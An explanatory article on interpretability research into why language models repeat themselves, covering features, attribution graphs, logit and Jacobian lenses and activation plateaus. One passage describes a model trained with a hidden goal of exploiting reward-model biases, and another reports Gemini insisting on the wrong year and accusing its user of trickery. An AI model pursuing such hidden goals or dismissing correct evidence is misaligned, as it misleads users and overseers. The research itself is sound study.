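# Why language models get stuck: what interpretability research says about repeated answers, loops and attractor-like internal states

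## What does it mean to say that a language model is stuck in a region?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Sometimes a model gets stuck and keeps returning to the same sentence, answer or theme, even when the user plainly wants something else. A common explanation is that the model has drifted into one region of an internal space, and that something about the region keeps it there. This idea comes from interpretability research, which studies what neural networks compute internally. Its vocabulary comes from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics about processes that run step by step.

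In 2025, Google's Gemini was working on a coding bug for a Reddit user when it began writing that it was a disgrace, first to its profession and eventually to all possible and impossible universes. It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times, as PC Gamer reported in *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025). Google's Logan Kilpatrick called this an "annoying infinite looping bug", according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025).

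Later that year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model gave the year as 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, but he wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it" (quoted in The Hans India, *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, 2025). The model's training text ran only through 2024 (Storyboard18, 2025), and its answer changed once it had live information from the internet (Digital Watch, *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, 2025).

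Models that write out their working before they answer can repeat themselves at greater length. One may reach a result, write "wait", check the result, reach it again, and repeat this cycle for pages.

Some conversations also drift the same way almost every time. When Anthropic let copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in symbols with almost no words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Ko and Geiping (2026) note in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that it remains poorly understood.

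People use the same phrase in all four cases. We have to know what the space is to judge whether the phrase fits any of them.

### The space inside the model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a typical model, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. This space is called the representation space, and a region is a set of points in it.

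Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, using many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs a weighted sum of what it reads at those positions. No head can read later tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the entire text. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe its job as transforming what attention has gathered and often as retrieving stored facts.

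Both parts add their output to what is already there:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update for layer ℓ as h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Δattention + ΔFFN, where h is the activation. The feed-forward part (FFN) reads the state after attention has added to it. Across all the layers, these updates make the final activation equal to the token's starting numbers plus everything the layers have added. A later layer can still cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite.

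After its last layer, the model multiplies the last token's activation by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is; at temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. The new token joins the text and the whole computation runs again. Since the scores come from a sum, researchers can split any token's score into the contributions of each attention head and each feed-forward part. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this decomposition in full.

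### What the directions mean

Most of the 4,096 numbers don't have a meaning of their own. A single unit often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space that tend to represent a recognisable concept or function. How far an activation extends along a direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation. It fits some concepts well, but others seem to need curved shapes or several directions at once.

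Models also seem to have more features than dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for exactly 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these extra directions to represent many features that overlap slightly. The hypothesis predicts units with mixed meanings, but such units can also arise when features do not outnumber units, so finding them does not confirm it.

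To pull the features apart again, researchers train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of directions:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that stays fixed after training, and each z is that feature's strength for the current token. Training jointly minimizes the squared gap between the activation and its reconstruction and a penalty on the total of the strengths. The penalty drives most of the z values to zero. If the autoencoder has 16 directions for every dimension, our 4,096 numbers become 65,536 candidate features, of which any one token uses only a few. People or other models then name each feature by looking at the text on which it is strong and guessing what that text has in common. Known problems with the method are that features can duplicate one another, a specific feature can take over part of what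 a general one represents, and the result depends on the settings and the random start of training.

"Region" can mean a set of activations that lie close together, or the set of activations in which some feature is strong. Activation spaces have no standard distance, so which activations count as close depends on how distance is measured. Some studies look for regions in text instead of activations. Ko and Geiping ran each reply through a separate program that turns text into 384 numbers, and found that conversations between copies of one model end in a region typical of that model. The activations of the models that wrote the text could still be behaving in several different ways.

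Finding information in an activation does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use that information. Causal claims require an intervention, and two kinds are standard.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run, then continues the computation. If the answer changes towards the other run's answer, the activation carried something that the answer depended on.

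Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. If the model's behaviour changes, this shows that the direction can influence that behaviour, though the model may also produce the same behaviour in other ways.

### Two kinds of movement

Talk of a model "moving" through its space mixes up two processes, and a good deal of confusion starts here.

One is movement across layers, the path of a single token's activation from the first layer to the last. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes the tradition of reading this path as a trajectory in which each layer takes one small step, much as a computer traces a curve with short straight segments. The same paper cautions that the motion alone does not determine what the model is computing. A more basic difficulty is that every layer has its own weights, the numbers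 fixed by training, so a model with 32 layers applies 32 different rules once each. Layer 20 may move the activation away from where layer 19 put it. The process also ends after layer 32, so one can't ask where the activation would eventually end up.

The other is movement across tokens, which can be tracked by following the newest token's activation at one layer as the model writes. Here the model applies the same weights at each step, which is much closer to what the mathematics requires, but it applies them to a text that keeps growing. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls the two kinds of movement vertical and horizontal, and concludes that no single activation captures the state of a model in mid-text. It found that distances between individual activations were noisy and a poor guide to whether two texts had diverged in meaning.

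A language model's full state is the text so far. Given the same weights and the same text, a model computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. The only things that pass from one token to the next are the new token itself and what attention retrieves from earlier positions, whose activations were also computed from the text. A model in normal use therefore has no separate internal state that could persist while the text changed. Across tokens, "stuck in a region" can only mean that many different texts lead to similar activations, and that from those activations the model writes text that leads back to the same region.

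A text that only grows can never return to an earlier state, but some summary of it can, such as the latest activation or the last few sentences. If the model's input is limited to a fixed number of recent tokens and it always picks the most likely next token, there are finitely many possible inputs, so one must eventually recur and the output will then cycle forever. But the number of possible inputs is so large that this guarantee can't explain a loop that begins after one paragraph.

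### What would count as an attractor

Mathematicians call a place where a process settles an attractor. For example, the rule x → 0.5x + 1 halves a number and then adds 1. Applying it repeatedly from 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, approaching 2. Starting from −6 gives −2, 0, 1, 1.5 and so on, also approaching 2. Each step halves the distance from 2, because (0.5x + 1) − 2 = 0.5(x − 2). After n steps from a starting value x₀, the result is 2 + (x₀ − 2)/2ⁿ.

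Here 2 is the attractor. Its basin, the set of starting points that end up there, is the entire number line. An attractor can also be a cycle that the process repeats forever, or a more complicated set.

The term "attractor" describes only where typical paths go, and does not imply that a force pulls them there. A footnote in *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a chapter of lecture notes on dynamics, mentions evolutionary biologists who objected to the term because it seemed to imply a supernatural or purposeful mechanism.

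The halving gives two tests. The first is whether different starting values converge. The starting values 10 and −6 are 16 apart, and after four steps the gap is 1. The second is whether the effect of a small push fades. If the process is moved from 2 to 2.1, the next values are 2.05 and 2.025. Staying at one value is not enough to pass these tests. Under the rule x → x, a process that starts at 2 stays there, but if it is pushed to 2.1, it stays at 2.1.

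Passing one test also doesn't guarantee passing the other. *Attraction and Repulsion* gives the example of a point that moves forward round a circle and slows to a halt at one mark. The point ends at the mark wherever it starts, but if something nudges it just past the mark, it travels all the way round before it comes back.

The third test, that leaving takes a large push, requires a rule with more than one attractor. The same notes give the example x → x²(3 − 2x), which has attractors at 0 and 1, with the boundary between their basins at ½. If the process is pushed from 1 down to 0.7, it climbs back toward 1 through 0.784 and 0.880, but if it is pushed down to 0.4, it continues to 0.352, then 0.284, and on toward 0. The smallest push that moves the process into the other basin measures how hard the attractor is to leave.

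In *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2021) review cases in which neuroscientists have shown that living circuits have attractors. As evidence, they require activity that stays within a small set of states, returns to that set after a disturbance, and remains stable for a long time without outside input holding it there. They allow that noise can eventually push a system out of an attractor. The condition about outside input is hard to apply to language models, because the text is an input at every step and the model wrote much of it.

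*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) bears on the test of whether different starts lead to the same region. It plots a model's internal activations for 28 prompts about four fictional worlds, and the prompts cluster by world although they share almost no keywords. The paper conjectures that the layers act like a dynamical system that maps related inputs to nearby regions. But the prompts in each cluster were about the same world, and any system that represents topic would place them near each other. A cluster is a place to start looking for an attractor, but one would still have to push the activations away from it and check whether they return.

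Jaca and colleagues very slightly changed the numbers that initially represented a prompt in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ran it at temperature zero, and compared pairs of runs. In roughly 90% of pairs, both runs at first produced exactly the same tokens, and the distance between their activations sometimes even shrank. Then a single token differed, and the runs quickly diverged. Measurements that ended before then would have suggested that the effect of the change was dying away. When the team limited how far back attention could reach, an intermediate limit kept the runs together permanently, because the altered prompt moved out of range before it could change a token. With a longer limit, the runs diverged again, because the effect of the change remained in earlier text that the model could still attend to.

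In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) studied large pushes by feeding GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserting text along the way. The results were sorted into clusters of text, like Ko and Geiping's. About 40 inserted tokens, or two sentences, were enough for half the runs to finish in a different cluster from their undisturbed twins. Two undisturbed twins also finished in different clusters about 35% of the time by chance, so the 50% figure overstates the effect of the insertions. Lasting escape was harder. When the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, an insertion of 400 tokens left only about 36% of runs outside their original cluster at the end. When it kept its full history, the figure passed 50% at about the same dose and reached 75–80% by 1,500 tokens. The model was the same in both set-ups, so the size of the push needed depended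 heavily on how much text the loop kept.

### Four candidate causes

If a model keeps returning to the same output, an attractor in its activations is one possible reason among at least four.

"Stuck in a region" suggests that something inside the model pulls it back to similar activations. The weights would map many different texts to that region, and the text generated from there would lead the model back to it. The best evidence would be a model that returns to the same region after researchers disturb its activations and also change the text it rereads. A return after disturbing only the activations is weaker evidence, because the unchanged text can restore them.

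A model could repeat itself because it rereads its own output, which doesn't require a special region of internal states. Once a sentence is in the context (all the text the model reads when it produces the next token), the model can copy it, and each copy gives it more to copy from. Some attention heads, called induction heads, work in nearly this way. They find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make what followed it more likely to come next. If this explanation is right, deleting the repeated sentences from the context should end the loop.

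A model can also get stuck because its vocabulary lacks the token it needs. At every step, the model has to turn its activation, which is thousands of numbers, into one token from a fixed list, and the next step begins from that token. If the prompt asks for a symbol that does not exist, the activation may combine features that no available token expresses. The model then writes the nearest token, which is wrong, and because the request is still in the context, it tries again and produces another near miss. Adding a suitable token to the vocabulary should stop the repetition, since the failure is in translating the activation into a token.

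The simplest remaining explanation is that training may have concentrated probability on a few answers, so that the model gives one of them nearly every time anyone asks. This doesn't require the model's internal state to move toward a region or return to it. A sign of this would be the same answer appearing immediately in a fresh conversation, where the model has no earlier output to copy.

These causes can also work together, as seems to have happened in Karpathy's argument with a model about the year. Training text that stopped in 2024 would have made "2024" the likely answer before the conversation began. The model's denials then became part of the context, along with the news articles that contradicted them, and both were input to its later answers. Putting the same articles in the first message of a new conversation would help separate the two causes. If the model still answered "2024",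 its earlier denials could not be the cause.

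## How does a prompt lead to an answer through internal features?

A wrong answer looks the same whether it came from training, from the model's own earlier text or from something inside the model. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to follow the steps between the prompt and the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how strongly each feature raised or lowered the others.

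### From Dallas to Austin

The units in a model's feed-forward parts have mixed meanings, so a diagram of them would be unreadable. The team therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the feed-forward parts. A transcoder's task is harder than a sparse autoencoder's because it must reproduce what the feed-forward parts compute from their input, using only a few active features at a time. "Cross-layer" means that each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of many later layers. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

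On its own, a replacement of this kind matches the original model's output in only about half of cases. To correct the mismatch on a given prompt, the team adds error nodes, which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so if much of an answer passes through them, the graph shows little beyond how much of the explanation is missing.

The team doesn't replace the attention layers. It records how much weight each head gave to each token in the original model, then keeps those weights fixed. A graph can therefore show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. This is a serious gap for research on repetition, because induction heads are attention heads.

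When attention is held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength times the weight of the connection between them. A feature with a strength of 3 and a connecting weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the next feature's input, and with a weight of −0.5 it subtracts 1.5. The team traces these contributions back from the output token, drops the nodes and arrows that barely affect it, and groups features with similar meanings by hand.

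One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A model could do this by memorizing a similar sentence or by first working out the state. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group the team labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. Texas and "say a capital" then activated "say Austin". The graph also had an arrow directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both a direct route and the two-step one.

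These results describe the substitute model, and the original Haiku might work differently. To check, the team set groups of features in Haiku to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Doing this to the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When the team did the same to "say a capital", the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

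The researchers also swapped the features for one US state with those for another. They ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and turned on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". The features for some replacements that weren't US states had to be turned on more strongly.

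Some of the agreement between the graphs and the experiments is automatic. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph. The model's final output is not guaranteed to match, so the output "Sacramento" is better evidence than the changes in the features.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Each graph covers one prompt and one next token, so explaining a loop would take a series of graphs and an account of what carries over from one to the next. The team often saw the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar connections each time, which suggests that some features represent the context steadily across tokens.

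The other finding is that Haiku can plan a rhyme before it writes the line. After a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them there and steering towards "green" changed the last word, while the same steering at any other token had no effect. The planned word influenced the whole line from that one position, where the model could retrieve it through attention as it wrote later tokens. A model can therefore keep heading towards the same word without that word's feature staying highly active as it writes. The team found such plans in about half of the poems they studied.

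### Holding one feature high

The clearest case of a single feature taking over a model's answers is Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration that the programmer Simon Willison mentions in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Willison noted in 2024 that Anthropic had extracted millions of understandable features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers held it far above its normal level while the model wrote. The model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects and, when asked what it was, said it was the bridge.

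This shows that a feature held high enough can make a model fixate, and the output looks exactly like that of a model stuck in one region. But the researchers reset the feature to a high value at every token, so the model could not leave that region. To test for an attractor, they would have had to stop setting the feature, delete the sentences about the bridge from the context, and check whether the feature's activation rose again.

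A model that fixates without intervention may also do so through a different mechanism. To show that a feature causes an ordinary loop, researchers would have to find that it becomes more active on its own before the repetition starts, and that reducing its activity stops the repetition. Studies of repetition features have tried something close to this.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that fixated without anyone holding a feature in place. Its training had given it a hidden goal of indulging the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. When the team asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate".

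No single feature was dominant in producing this fixed answer. Features for pleasing reward models promoted it only weakly, and more of the push came from features for things like herbs and aromatics, which have no obvious link to chocolate but had come to promote the word directly. Training seems to have attached the answer to recipes in general. Even so, the answer changed to "vegetables" when the team steered against the features for pleasing reward models. Someone who tried only that intervention could easily have concluded that those features were the main cause.

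Other fixed answers may be defaults. In Haiku, some features are active whenever the model is answering as an assistant, and these directly activate "can't answer" features. Features for familiar names and questions with known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. A model that works this way could refuse question after question because nothing suppressed the default.

All these accounts depend on the features that a particular autoencoder or transcoder found, and the names given to those features are less reliable than they look. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that naming a feature from the text that activates it assumes that every feature has a meaning. Some features may instead have a role that comes from the autoencoder's training objective. A feature labelled "loop" because it activates strongly in loops could cause loops, respond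 to them, or be a by-product of how the autoencoder was trained.

### Reading an unfinished answer

A much cheaper tool is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about the early language model GPT-2. A logit is the score that a model gives to a token before it turns scores into probabilities. The lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's last step to it straight away, as if the remaining layers did not exist. *TriLens* (2026) writes it as:

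lens(z) = softmax(W_U · Norm(z))

Here z is the activation, Norm is the model's final rescaling, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The matrix W_U has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the activation: multiply the two lists number by number, then add up the results. As a toy example, suppose that an activation has only three numbers, for how much it has to do with the sea, with horses and with emojis. A user asks for a seahorse emoji, and the activation reaches (2, 1.5, 3). Leaving out the rescaling, a vocabulary of four tokens gives:

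| Token | Row | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 51% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 | 31% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 11% |
| Moon emoji | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 7% |

A seahorse emoji with the row (1, 1, 1) would score 6.5 and get about 70% of the probability. But there is no such row, so the fish gets the highest probability instead. The softmax always divides 100% of the probability among the tokens that exist, and the result doesn't show that the best match is missing.

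### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that defines emojis, has no seahorse. In 2025, users discovered that asking ChatGPT about one could set off a long, confused reply. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes the chatbot going back and forth through various emojis without producing a seahorse. That year, Theia Vogel published an analysis of the failure that used the logit lens to examine a language model's internal representations. In a later essay that discusses Vogel's work, Spicker sees the failure as a sign that a model can contain a good deal of information about the world and still lack information about which symbols it can write.

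The explanation that Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes is the toy calculation on a larger scale. To write any emoji, a model has to build an activation close to that emoji's row in the unembedding matrix. For a seahorse it combines "seahorse" and "emoji", as it would for an animal that has one. The output layer compares this activation with every row and picks a near match, such as a fish. (Many real emojis take several tokens, so the miss can come partway through the symbol.)

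The fish is then part of the text, and the model often writes a correction. But the request is still unmet, so the model tries again and produces another answer that is close but wrong.

seahorse-bench, a website that collects models' answers to the question, has a run by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in which the model offers the dolphin more than a dozen times in a row. Twice along the way it states that the symbol is a dolphin, then offers it again. The missing token explains the first dolphin well. By the twelfth, the context is full of nearly identical sentences that end in a dolphin, and copying alone could produce the next one. ChatGPT's run through different emojis is harder to put down to copying, since each new emoji departs from the ones before it.

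All of this can be explained without an attractor. The activation for "seahorse emoji" keeps coming back, but the model can rebuild it at every step from the user's request, which is still in the text.

Training also plays a part, because a model tries to write the emoji only if it has learned to treat it as real. duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible explanations from Vogel. Many people in the training data may believe in the emoji, or models, like people, may infer it from the other sea animals in Unicode. The false memory is common among humans. According to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026), Unicode declined a proposal for a seahorse in 2018, though a Toshiba word processor from 1988 included one in place of the dragon in the zodiac.

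Newer models often answer correctly that there is no seahorse emoji. In *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a debate between models staged by the company Opper, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all said there isn't one, while the older GPT-5 insisted that there is. In Opper's *What color is the seahorse emoji*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected the premise that the emoji exists, but Grok 4.3 called it blue and Gemini 3.5 Flash called it orange. These are single runs, and in the first the models could read one another's arguments. We also can't learn much about the output layer from the correct answers, because a model that answers "no" never has to find a token for the seahorse. When Kimi K2.5 accepted a request for the emoji in another Opper debate, it produced a squid.

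### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept in the same direction that the last layer uses for it. This is roughly true near the end of the model but often false in earlier layers. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the last layer reads "spider" from the first and "moon" from the second, but layer 15 stores "spider" in the second. The logit lens would read the activation (0, 2) at layer 15 as "moon".

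In July 2026 Anthropic published a correction for this, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per tiny change in one number of the middle activation. The team measures these sensitivities for a token at position t, both on its own final activation and on those of later tokens t′, then averages them over positions and 1,000 prompts:

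J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the spider example, J would swap the two numbers, turning (0, 2) into (2, 0), and the lens would output "spider". If J changes nothing, the formula is the same as the logit lens.

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. Including later positions lets the lens pick up a concept that the model won't use until several words later. Averaging over many texts removes uses of the concept that are specific to one sentence. An older method, the tuned lens, trains its table to predict the model's output from each layer. The team found that it tends to skip to the answer and miss the steps before it.

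Each word in the vocabulary now has a direction at each layer. The team uses the term "J-space" for the set of activations that are combinations of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations. The paper's title comes from global workspace theory, a proposal in neuroscience that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes. The team argues that the J-space has a similar function but takes no position on whether models have experiences.

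### Swapping words inside the model

To test whether the model uses these directions, the team measured how far an activation extended along two word directions, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the amounts for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

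Across 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step, swapping that step made the matching new answer the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The team also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "ant" direction might have worked because it partly encoded "6". Swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model worked out the animal before the number.

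In another test, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) swapped France for China in prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The swap was less reliable across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, where it worked 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept was already weak in the lens. It did badly with number words, perhaps because models handle small numbers elsewhere, or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

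The team also split the full representation of a concept into its J-space part and the remainder. In a task where the model silently picks an item, such as a sport, and then names it, swapping in the J-space part of a different item brought that item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, although it made up about 93% of the variation. A study that looked for stuck regions by measuring distances between whole activations would mostly measure this remainder.

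A word can appear in the lens without determining what the model writes next. In an experiment with a Spanish passage, the team swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named French as the passage's language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in each task. So a word that the lens shows throughout a loop may have nothing to do with keeping the loop going.

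Removing the strongest contents of the J-space had a similarly uneven effect. According to Anthropic, the model still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages, but its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. If continuing text mostly doesn't depend on these contents, repeating a sentence may not either, and the lens would then be unlikely to reveal why the model repeats itself.

Anthropic commissioned an outside assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. The reviewer accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it, but is less sure of the finer claims about how that memory works. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step. That would also fit a model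 that stores a general "Frenchness" and combines it with "capital city", without first working out the country.

According to the review, the lens is also likely to produce many false positives and miss many concepts. The lens has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. An error matters more in a swap than in a reading, because the swap also adds the error to the activation.

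The Jacobian lens doesn't always beat the older logit lens. In a small independent test on GPT-2, the logit lens was better at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers of the 124-million-parameter version and at 22 of 23 layers of the 355-million-parameter version. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is supposed to be its strength. The test used at most 150 texts to build the lens, while Anthropic used 1,000 prompts, but going from 30 texts to 150 had barely helped. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test didn't look for unspoken intermediate steps. The results are a reason to check the Jacobian lens separately on each model, but they don't contradict the swap results on Claude and Qwen.

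In another experiment, Anthropic's team had models copy out an unrelated sentence while thinking about a concept, while ignoring it, or with no instruction at all. When the concept wasn't mentioned, it almost never appeared in the lens. It appeared more often when models were told to ignore it, though less often than when they were told to think about it. Blunter orders such as "Don't think about" suppressed it less well than "ignore", and a bare mention could bring it up almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. A concept can appear in the lens without appearing in the model's output. Still, when a model returns to a subject it was told to drop, part of the reason may be that the user has just named it again.

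## Do the layers pull different inputs towards the same internal state?

If something inside a model pulls it towards the same internal state, the effect might be visible as a single token passes through the layers. Researchers look for it by changing an activation in an early layer and checking whether the change lasts to the final layer, or by giving the model different prompts and checking whether the activations converge.

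### Plateaus and jumps

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the last token's activation after the first layer. Call these activations A and B. The team then ran the first prompt again, but replaced A with a blend of the two and let the remaining layers run. The blend was A + α(B − A), so α = 0 gives A, α = 1 gives B, and α = 0.5 is halfway. For 50 values of α, they measured how far the final activation had moved:

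d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

F stands for all the layers after the first, and the bars mean ordinary straight-line distance.

If the layers responded in proportion to the change, d would rise in a straight line as α increased. For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", d in a small Qwen2 model barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For two sentences that differed only in ending with "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", d rose in nearly a straight line. The team calls the flat stretches stable regions and takes the nearly straight line as a sign that both endings lie in the same region. The evidence for the shared region is weaker, because the team scaled every curve to end at 1, which hides how large the total change was.

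They then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books through Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, and the jump steepened during training, so models learn these stable regions. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that causes the plateaus. The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper as they left more layers between the blend and the measurement. When they froze the output of the feed-forward parts, so that it was the same for every blend, the plateaus disappeared. Freezing the attention output changed little. The blends were evenly spaced at first but clustered near the two original activations as they passed through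 the layers.

The rule x → x²(3 − 2x), which has attractors at 0 and 1, does the same thing to numbers. Here x plays the part of a blend's position between the two prompts:

| Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.336 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.611 | 0.664 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.880 | 0.960 |
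| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The numbers 0.45 and 0.55 start 0.1 apart and end 0.33 apart, while 0.1 and 0.3 move closer together. Repeated steps can therefore turn a gradual change into two plateaus with a sharp jump between them. But the table applies one rule to one number, while a model applies a different rule at every layer to thousands of numbers. The line between two prompts is also only one path through the space of values those numbers can take.

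### Pushing towards a concept

Plateaus could mean that the layers correct errors. If features overlap, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, each active feature leaks slightly into the others. A model that computes with such features has to remove the leakage without removing the features. It should therefore respond more to a push along a feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of features.

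Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating activations. To turn an activation a through an angle θ towards a direction d, they compute:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d⊥

Here d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a, scaled to length 1. The rotation changes the activation's direction but not its length. By default, they rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts.

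Small rotations had almost no effect. To compare directions, the researchers recorded the angle at which the effect reached half its maximum, or half the smaller of the two maximums for a pair of directions. They call this the plateau-breaking angle, although the effect is already partway through its steep rise at that angle.

They built a concept direction by averaging the differences between matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations towards one concept, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two. The results fit this curve:

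(u₁/s₁)ᵖ + (u₂/s₂)ᵖ = 1

Here s₁ and s₂ are the pushes needed to break the plateau along each direction alone, and u₁ and u₂ are the parts of a mixed push that lie along each direction. The exponent p measures how much harder the plateau is to break with a mixture. If breaking it takes the same push along either direction alone, an even mixture takes 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times that push. The mixture takes the same push when p = 2 and about 5% more when p = 2.3. The extra approaches 41% as p grows without limit.

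In Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.30 for concept directions, 2.19 for sparse autoencoder features and 2.02 for random directions. It was also 2.02 for a stricter control, in which the researchers averaged the differences between randomly paired texts. When they gradually turned the concept directions into random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. For concept directions, p was also above 2 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families.

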